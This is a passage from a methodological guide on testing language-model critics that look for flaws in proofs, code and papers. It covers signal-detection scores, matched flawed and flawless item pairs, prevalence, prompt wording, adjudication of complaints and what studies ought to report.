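A solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so a correct final answer doesn't make it a flawless control. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a critic rejected all 195 of the selected solutions with wrong answers, but also 181 of the 195 with right ones. Treating the second group as flawless would give the critic a false-alarm rate of 93%. Human reviewers checked eight of those 181 rejections and agreed with every one. The sample is small, but it suggests that many of the supposed false alarms were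 real detections of bad reasoning.

Sometimes an experimenter knows which parts of a control to trust. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) tested a critic on 112 diagrams of how premises support or block a conclusion. Annotators had verified the structure of the diagrams, but a program had filled in other fields mechanically. Of the critic's 261 objections, 218 concerned one of these fields, and most of those were justified. The researchers therefore counted only objections to the verified structure and found that the critic had wrongly objected to 11 of the 112 diagrams.

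### Who should decide whether a complaint is real

When the controls may contain flaws, someone has to adjudicate the critic's complaints about them. At the rates in the example above, the critic flags 83 of 1,000 controls, and a perfect adjudicator would find that 45 of those 83 are flawed. Moving these 45 out of the control group leaves 38 false alarms among 955 items, or 4.0%, even though the group still includes five flawed items that the critic missed.

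Matching a complaint to a recorded flaw is fairly easy, and language models seem to do it well. In the peer-review study, the votes of the three models that did the matching correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. One of the researchers checked 132 of the decisions for a single paper without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with 127. In all five disagreements, the models credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so they may be slightly generous.

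Deciding whether a new complaint is true is much harder. When three models judged general complaints about the unaltered papers, their votes correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58. The human check didn't cover these judgments, so the false-positive rates are less reliable than the detection rates. The researchers also included ambiguous complaints in the total but didn't count them as false. A second rate that counts them all as false would show how much that choice affects the results.

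Zubeldia and colleagues checked the mathematical complaints with the mathematics module of Skepthical, a reviewing system they had built and were testing in the same benchmark. Skepthical had low false-positive rates, 2.8% on astrophysics and 4.0% on machine learning, but its own mathematical complaints had in effect already passed the check applied to other systems' complaints. The module may also fail to recognise real errors. In Skepthical's astrophysics reviews, it identified only 7 of the 31 seeded mathematical errors that the whole system caught. Checking a specific complaint is easier than finding an error unprompted, so the module may be a better adjudicator than this suggests, but some of the many mathematical complaints counted as false may have been right.

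The best adjudicator is therefore an expert in the subject who didn't build the test items and doesn't know which critic made the complaint. Someone who built the controls has a reason to defend them, and a model that is also being tested may overrate answers like its own. In the hardware audit, both judges rated explanations from their own developer's models more favourably, by up to 9 points in Claude Sonnet's case. Zubeldia and colleagues found no such favouritism in the matching of seeded errors, so the risk seems to depend on the task. Where the work can be run, a test is better than any opinion, and a critic can support a claim that a program fails by supplying an input on which it fails.

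Expert time is expensive, so it makes sense to use it where models are least reliable. Experts could judge all the complaints about controls, or a random sample of them, and spot-check the matches to seeded flaws. In the hardware study, a person checked all 50 reasons that the judges had called false and confirmed that 48 were. A separate check of 96 accepted reasons found none that described a nonexistent defect.

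Agreement among critics is a useful sign that a label needs checking, but it is not proof that the label is wrong. All twelve hardware models were right about the faulty control, yet at least half of them misjudged a module in 22 of the 114 pairs. Checking only the flagged controls also biases the results, because it can turn false alarms into hits but can't reveal a flaw that every critic missed. An expert should therefore also read a random sample of the unflagged controls.

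Experimenters can test a model adjudicator before relying on it. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), which studies how models explain security vulnerabilities in software, inserted known errors into valid explanations and measured how many its adjudicator caught. Such a test also needs valid explanations with no inserted errors, because an adjudicator that rejects every explanation would catch every inserted error.

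## Setting prevalence and instructions so that scores can be compared

Imagine two studies of the same critic. In Study A, half the items are flawed and the instruction is neutral. In Study B, 90% are flawed and the prompt says that an error exists. The critic's d′ is 2.12 in both studies, but that statement lowers its criterion from −0.22 to −0.72.

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 96% |
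| False-alarm rate | 20% | 37% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| J (from unrounded rates) | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.12 |

A reader who compared F1 scores would think that Study B had the better critic. Changing one thing at a time shows where the gap in F1 comes from:

| F1 | 50% flawed | 90% flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral instruction | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Error-asserting instruction | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Most of the gap in F1 comes from prevalence. Under the neutral instruction, raising the share of flawed items from 50% to 90% adds 0.08. Telling the critic that an error exists then adds 0.02, but on the balanced set it would have subtracted 0.03, so the instruction's share of the gap depends on which change comes first. Prevalence doesn't affect J, which makes it easier to interpret. Its whole fall from 0.70 to 0.60 comes from the instruction. Study B's F1 is also less impressive than it looks, because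 a critic that flagged everything would score 0.95 on that set.

F1 would still be untrustworthy if every study fixed prevalence at 50%. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested models on pairs of functions (short units of code), one with a security vulnerability and one with the fix, so exactly half the items were flawed. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often the model flagged both versions of a pair. Its correlation with how often the model judged both correctly was 0.16, which could be chance.

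### Matched versions of each item

The first step in avoiding these problems is to pair each flawed item with a flawless version that differs only in the flaw. This version is the original text if the experimenter seeded the flaw, or the corrected text if the flaw was natural. The paired items then have nearly the same topic, length and difficulty. The flawless versions still need checking for flaws nobody planted (see "Telling real detections from invented flaws").

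A pair has four possible outcomes. The critic can be right about both versions, flag both, pass both, or reverse them by flagging only the flawless one. The hit rate is the share of pairs with both right plus the share with both flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share with both flagged plus the share reversed. Subtracting one from the other cancels the pairs with both flagged:

J = share with both right − share reversed

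Cichoń and Dmitruk call this the net score, and *AEGIS* (2026), which also tests vulnerability detectors on pairs, calls it VP-S. Three of the models in the first study, each tested on 1,000 pairs, show how much the choice of score matters:

| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both passed | Reversed | J | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.16 | 0.63 |
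| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.10 | 0.59 |

Of these three, Qwen gets the most pairs right, GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 and Opus has the highest J. The share of pairs right is a poor score by itself, because a critic that tossed a coin for each function would get 25% of pairs right, and 65 of the 68 models in the study scored lower than that. That critic would also reverse 25% of pairs, so its J would be zero.

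Pairs also make J more precise, because a critic tends to give both versions of a text the same verdict, and this shared tendency cancels out in the difference. For Opus, the standard error of J is 1.3 percentage points. With the same rates on 1,000 flawed and 1,000 unrelated flawless functions, it would be 2.1 points, and the experimenter would need about 2.6 times as many items to bring it down to 1.3.

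The critic shouldn't see both versions of a function in one call. Fixes usually add code, so the fixed version is longer in 87.5% of these pairs. A critic that saw both could identify the vulnerable version that often by choosing the shorter one.

The scoring rule has to cover both versions. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a pair counts as correct only if the critic reports the known vulnerability in the flawed version and doesn't report it in the fixed one. *From SFT to RL* (2026) likewise checks whether the critic still reports the repaired flaw. Neither check catches a critic that invents a different flaw in the fixed code. To cover that case, the code-auditing study also counts every unmatched finding as a false alarm. It describes this as a pessimistic upper bound, so reporting both counts gives readers a range.

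### One item per call, under both instructions

The critic should judge one item per call, since other items in the prompt can change its verdicts. *Judged in Company* recommends this for ambiguous items and notes that caching the shared instruction avoids most of the extra cost.

Every critic then judges every item under a neutral instruction, which serves as the common arm for comparing studies. Yang also recommends this default, and advises against stating an expected number of errors unless the experiment is about the effect of doing so. A second arm uses an error-asserting instruction. The two prompts should differ in as little as possible, for example:

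- **Neutral:** "This proof may or may not contain an error. Check it, give your reasons, then answer FLAW or NO FLAW."
- **Error-asserting:** "This proof contains an error. Check it, give your reasons, then answer FLAW or NO FLAW."

The answer format is the same in both, so a critic that finds nothing can always report that. Crossing two instructions with two versions of each item gives four cells:

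| | Flawed version | Flawless version |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral instruction | Hits | False alarms |
| Error-asserting instruction | Hits when the assertion is true | False alarms when it is false |

If calls share no memory, the same critic can judge the same item in both arms without its first answer affecting its second, whereas a human referee would remember the proof. The temperature should be the same in all four cells because it can affect both sensitivity and the criterion (see the first section).

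Studies most often leave out the lower right cell. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) shows what it adds. The paper tested three prompts for a model that looks for errors in written chains of reasoning. Replacing a general prompt with one based on a list of error types raised detection of omitted steps by 48 percentage points, with no extra false alarms on clean chains. A third prompt, aimed specifically at omissions, added another 11 points but raised false alarms from 20% to 50%, which a test without clean chains would have missed.

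In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a prompt that emphasised verification raised the detection rate for 145 known errors in manuscripts from 12.1% to 22.2%. The models may have become better at finding errors, or they may only have reported more problems.

### Several wordings of each instruction

If an evaluation compares just one neutral prompt with one prompt that says an error exists, any accidental difference in phrasing becomes part of the measured effect, so each condition needs several wordings. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) provide a good model in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, although they studied refusals of unsafe requests, not critique. They wrote eight kinds of system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) at three levels of clarity, with three wordings of each, and kept the requests the same.

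Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit, and refusing a safe one counted as a false alarm. The average criterion was 0.30 under prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.55 under prompts that emphasised answering, and it was lower under the refusing prompts in all 13 models. The kind of prompt also affected d′, but less strongly and less consistently than it affected the criterion. Clearer instructions also made models readier to refuse, without reliably changing d′. The three most capable models judged only 28 to 30 requests each, so their results are rough.

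More items can't make up for having too few wordings. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates the sources of error in an average score. Leaving out several smaller terms, the variance is:

variance = (variance between items) / N + (variance between wordings) / V

where N is the number of items and V the number of wordings. Suppose a critic's true hit rate is 80% and varies between equivalent wordings with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With 200 flawed items and one wording, the standard error is 4.9 points. Using 800 items lowers it only to 4.2, but giving the original 200 items four wordings lowers it to 3.5. Both options need 800 calls, and the second needs no new flaws.

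The number of wordings needed depends on how much wording affects the scores, and Messing suggests measuring this with a small pilot that varies whatever will vary in use. In a pilot on safety ratings, wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance and the choice of judge for 43.8%. The wordings must also keep the task, the answer format and the amount of reasoning the same. A prompt that also asks for a fix is a different condition, and averaging it with the others would hide its effect.

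### Varying prevalence only where the critic can see it

A critic that judges one item per call and isn't told what share of the items are flawed can't adjust to that share. Paying to rerun it on sets with 10% and 90% flawed items is therefore unnecessary, because the formula for precision gives its precision at both shares. The rerun results would probably also be noisier.

Prevalence is worth varying when the deployed critic will see evidence of it, for instance because it reviews files in batches or keeps a record of its verdicts. As in the batch test proposed earlier, only the items around the test items should then change. If the prompt will also state a share, the stated and experienced shares need separate settings:

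| | 20% of neighbours flawed | 80% of neighbours flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt states 20% | Consistent | Prompt too low |
| Prompt states 80% | Prompt too high | Consistent |

A study with only the two cells where the stated and actual shares of flawed items match can't show whether the critic responded to the number it was told or to the items it read. With all four cells, comparing rows gives the effect of the stated share, and comparing columns gives the effect of the other items in the set. A version with no stated share is also useful, because even a statement of 50% shifted the criterion in Laubrock's experiment.

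### How many items of each kind

If the mix doesn't affect the critic, the experimenter can choose it for precision. The 95% margin on a rate p measured on n items is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose a critic with a true hit rate of 80% is tested on 400 items. If half the items are flawed, the hit rate is estimated from 200 items, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. If 5% are flawed, it is estimated from only 20 items, and the margin grows to 17.5 points. A test set with a realistically low prevalence therefore gives only a rough estimate of how often the critic finds flaws.

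Equal numbers of flawed items and controls are a safe choice, and matched pairs produce them automatically. With unpaired items, an unequal split can give a more precise estimate of J. For example, if the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the best split of 400 items is 259 flawed items and 141 controls. But this reduces the margin of error on J only from 6.3 points to 6.1, and choosing the split requires knowing both rates in advance.

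The experimenter can estimate how the critic would do where flaws are rarer by putting its measured hit and false-alarm rates, and the share of flawed items in deployment, into the formulas in "How the share of flawed items changes scores when the critic's behaviour stays the same". If 2% of the work is flawed, a critic with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate has a precision of about 25%. This estimate assumes that the critic gets the same instruction in deployment and that the flaws there are about as hard to find.

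At low prevalence, the false-alarm rate needs a tighter margin of error than the hit rate. Measuring a 5% rate to within 2 points takes about 456 controls, and even then, precision in the example could range from 35% if the true rate were 3% to 19% if it were 7%. A team that plans to use a critic where flaws are rare should therefore add extra controls to its matched pairs.

A test with no false alarms can also overstate a critic's precision. If a critic raises none on 200 controls, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%, by the usual 95% bound. At 2% prevalence, its precision could then be as low as 52%, although its measured precision on the test set would be 100%.

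Small test sets rarely separate models of similar ability. In the vulnerability study, the 95% interval for the share of pairs a model got right was about ±5 points with 200 pairs and ±2.5 points with 1,000. When Cichoń and Dmitruk ranked seven models on each of six benchmarks, they could statistically separate adjacent models in only 3 of 36 comparisons.

### Separating wording from a critic's disagreement with itself

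A critic may pass a proof under a neutral prompt but flag it under a prompt that says an error exists. The assertion may have changed the verdict, but the verdict might also have changed if the experimenter had sent the same prompt twice. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measures these two kinds of change separately.

They had 25 models judge items from existing human-labelled collections. Each item went to the model four times: twice with one wording of the instruction and twice with another. One pair of wordings was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." The cost of rewording is the difference between two agreement rates:

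cost of rewording = agreement between wordings − agreement between repeats of the same wording

A negative result means that rewording the prompt changed more verdicts than repeating it did. On factual statements, the closest of the four tasks to critique, Llama 3 8B gave the same verdict on 99.8% of repeats but on only 88.4% of reworded prompts, a drop of 11.4 percentage points. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the drop was 4.4 points. The average drop was 5.7 points on factual statements, 4.5 when judges chose the better of two responses and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages.

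The figure was 18.1 points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. It fell to 7.4 points when the researchers reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", so the scale accounted for much of the excess. A critic that rates the severity of flaws on a five-point scale will probably look less stable than one that gives a yes-or-no verdict, even if its underlying judgments are equally steady.

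Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that the subtraction can make a judge look less sensitive to wording than it is if the judge often disagrees with itself, because rewording then has little agreement left to reduce. When they ran Claude Haiku through an agent harness (software that lets a model work through tasks in steps) with 50 items per batch, its agreement with itself on factual statements fell from 100% to 91%. The drop in agreement attributed to rewording shrank from 4.4 points to 1.0, although the judge had not become more stable. They do not interpret results where agreement between repeats is below 90%.

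For yes-or-no verdicts, if a critic flags an item with probability p under one wording and q under the other, the expected change in agreement is −(p − q)². Suppose a new wording raises the chance of flagging every item from 50% to 70%. The flagged share rises by 20 points, but agreement falls by only 4. A wording that moves a few items from a certain "no" to a certain "yes" has a much more visible effect on agreement. The measure also ignores the direction of the change and the correct answers, so it can't replace hits and false alarms.

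Neutral rewording provides a useful baseline for measuring the effect of asserting that an error exists. In the crossed design, the experimenter can send one neutral prompt twice, then a reworded neutral prompt, then one that asserts an error. Suppose the critic changes 3% of its verdicts on flawless items when the prompt is repeated, 8% when the neutral prompt is reworded, and 20% when the prompt asserts an error. Then 12 of the 20 percentage points go beyond what ordinary rewording would produce. If the assertion had changed only 8% of verdicts, there would be little reason to attribute the changes to its content.

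A design with 200 pairs, two instructions, three wordings of each and one repeat of every prompt takes 4,800 calls per model. Repeating the prompts on only a quarter of the pairs would reduce this to 3,000 and still give a fair idea of the critic's consistency.

### Comparing models of different sizes or training stages

A larger or later model may respond more strongly to being told that an error exists. If so, the gap between two models' scores depends on the instruction, and the relevant test is for an interaction between model and instruction.

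Consider two checkpoints of one model that both have a d′ of 2.12 and a criterion of −0.22 under the neutral instruction. The error-asserting instruction lowers the criterion by 0.10 for the earlier checkpoint and by 0.50 for the later one.

| | Earlier: hits | Earlier: false alarms | Later: hits | Later: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Error-asserting | 92% | 23% | 96% | 37% |

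The interaction, which is the later checkpoint's change minus the earlier one's, is about 5 percentage points for hits and 14 for false alarms. With 200 pairs, and treating the cells as independent, the 95% margins are about 7.5 and 12 points, so 200 pairs would probably be too few to detect the interaction in hits but might well be enough for the one in false alarms. Interactions need large samples because the estimate combines the noise of four rates. If all four rates were similar, estimating the interaction as precisely as one rate would take four times as many items.

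Testing the instruction's effect on each checkpoint separately is a common mistake. The effect might be statistically significant for the later checkpoint and not for the earlier one even if the two were almost equal. The test has to be on the difference between the two effects.

A regression can do this for hits and false alarms together. Let x be +½ for a flawed item and −½ for a flawless one. The signal detection formulas from the first section then combine into one equation:

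z(probability of flagging) = −c + d′x

The experimenter lets the criterion (c) and discrimination (d′) each depend on the model, the instruction and their interaction. The interaction term shows whether the instruction changes that measure more for one model than for the other. In the example, it is −0.40 for c and zero for d′.

The regression should also include random effects for items and wordings, since some proofs attract more flags than others whatever the prompt. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) argues for such mixed models in AI evaluation generally. *New Report*, a summary of that work by NIST, the US standards agency, explains that a comparison can be about the exact questions in a benchmark or about all questions of the same kind. Two models can differ reliably on the benchmark's questions without differing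 reliably across all similar questions. Claims about which critic is better usually require a reliable difference across all similar questions.

An interaction can be large even when models look the same under one prompt. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used a mixed model to compare how accurately people and language models interpreted conditional sentences. The two groups didn't differ reliably on the baseline prompts, but on the experimental prompts the language models' odds of a correct answer, relative to people's, were about 24 times lower. In Messing's safety pilot, wording alone accounted for almost none of the variance, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%, evidently because judges reacted to the same wordings in different ways that mostly averaged out.

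A model's size doesn't seem to reliably predict how sensitive it is to rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording lowered the scores of the 8, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen3 by 6.0, 4.2 and 4.4 points respectively on factual statements, and by 3.2, 0.4 and 3.6 points on passage relevance. These models are all from one family, and the study included no OpenAI models.

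### Scores near the ceiling

A false interaction can appear when one model is close to a perfect score. Suppose an instruction lowers the criterion of two models from 0 to −0.5. The hit rate of a model with a d′ of 2.12 rises from 86% to 94%, while that of a model with a d′ of 4 rises from 98% to 99%. Both criteria moved by the same amount, but the weaker model seems far more suggestible when the change is measured in percentage points. The regression above avoids this error because it works on the z scale.

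It can't help when a model catches every flaw, since z is then infinite. The usual fix, which Gupta and Tanwisuth use, adds half a hit to the count and one item to the total:

adjusted hit rate = (hits + 0.5) / (flawed items + 1)

The false-alarm rate gets the same adjustment. But the adjusted d′ of a critic that catches every flaw depends on how many flaws the test contains. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, d′ is about 3.6 for a critic that catches all 200 flaws in a test and 3.2 for one that catches all 50 in a smaller test. Using harder flaws is a better solution. Evaluators should run a pilot to find items on which the strongest model misses some flaws and the weakest finds some.

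### Base models that do not follow instructions

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is harder, because the base model may continue the text instead of answering. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests linguistic analysis, human graders scored the two base models at 2.5% and 2.7%, far below their post-trained versions. The base and post-trained models also had different prompts and output limits, so the gap can't be attributed to post-training alone.

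Laubrock's method deals with much of this. It reads the verdict from the probabilities of the two answer words, so base and post-trained models can receive the same plain prompt. Laubrock averaged over both orders of the answer options. This proved essential because the base version of OLMo 2 favoured "AI" for 89% of the short chat messages with one order and for none with the other. Laubrock left a condition out of the statistical tests if the model gave the two answer words less than 30% of its total probability.

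The probabilities also help when a model gives nearly every item the same verdict. In 23 of Laubrock's 36 conditions, more than 95% of the texts received the same verdict. Hit and false-alarm rates contain almost no information in such cases, but the model may still give the flawed items slightly higher probabilities. AUROC, the ranking measure described earlier, can detect this difference and can be converted to d′ using d′ = √2 × z(AUROC). This approach needs access to the model's probabilities and doesn't suit critics that reason at length before answering.

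Laubrock's results also show why a comparison of training stages needs several prompt wordings. Across three prompts, post-training lowered d′ on authorship judgments in 39 of 54 comparisons. But only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type showed a decrease under all three prompts. For most of the other 10, a study with a single prompt could have reported either an increase or a decrease, depending on the prompt.

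Worked examples can teach a base model the answer format, but they also expose it to a particular proportion of flawed items. Both models should get the same examples, half flawed and half flawless, with the order varied between runs.

Output limits can cause a similar problem with post-trained models. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that GPT-5.2 gave no verdict in 19.3% of its answers when the limit was 1,024 tokens, but always gave one when the limit was 32,768. An experimenter who counted missing verdicts as "no flaw" would see hits and false alarms fall together, and could mistake the effect of a short limit for a strict criterion. In the same study, the base version of Qwen3-8B had a J of −0.02 and the instruction-trained version had a J of 0.12. Fewer than 5% of the base model's answers lacked a readable verdict, so missing answers can't explain much of that gap. However, the study used only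 one wording.

### One standard prompt or each deployment's own

If every laboratory used the same neutral prompt, readers could compare results across papers, and developers would have less opportunity to pick the prompt that makes their model look best. Messing estimates that averaging over judges and wordings where they matter would reduce this opportunity by about 43%.

However, few deployed critics will receive that prompt. A tool that runs after a failed test may tell its critic that the code has a bug, and a test with a neutral instruction could greatly understate how often that critic raises false alarms. A single prompt can also favour models that happen to respond well to it, as the long reviewing prompt favoured Gemini in the study of peer reviewers. Even with identical wording, an estimate from one setting may not hold in another, as the results for Claude Haiku in an agent harness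 show.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* argues that the best prompt depends on what each kind of error costs, and the two imaginary studies at the start of this section make that concrete. With its 6 extra hits and 17 extra false alarms per 100 items of each kind, the error-asserting instruction lowers the total cost only if:

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > 2.7 × (1 − π) / π

where π is the share of flawed items and 2.7 is the ratio of the two increases before rounding. If 10% of the work is flawed, a miss has to be about 24 times as costly as a false alarm. If 90% is flawed, the error-asserting instruction is worthwhile even when a miss costs a third as much as a false alarm. A standard prompt can't settle this choice, because the answer differs between a team that screens finished software and one that examines code already known to fail.

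The best compromise is to run both the neutral arm, for comparison with other studies, and an arm with the deployment's own prompt, for deciding whether to use the critic. The second arm adds calls but needs no new items, and building and checking the items usually takes the most work. If only one arm is feasible, a paper about the abilities of different models should use the neutral instruction, and a team choosing a critic for a particular job should use the prompt that the critic will receive.

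### What to report

A reader can recalculate most of the scores in this section if a study reports:

- the number of flawed items and flawless controls, whether they are matched, and who checked the controls;
- the exact text of every prompt, including any stated share, together with the temperature and output limit;
- how many items the critic saw in each call, their order and the share that were flawed, and whether it could see its earlier verdicts;
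- hits, false alarms and missing verdicts as raw counts, for each model under each instruction, with the four outcomes if the items are paired;
- the scoring rule, including whether a hit requires naming the actual flaw and which complaints about a control count as false alarms.
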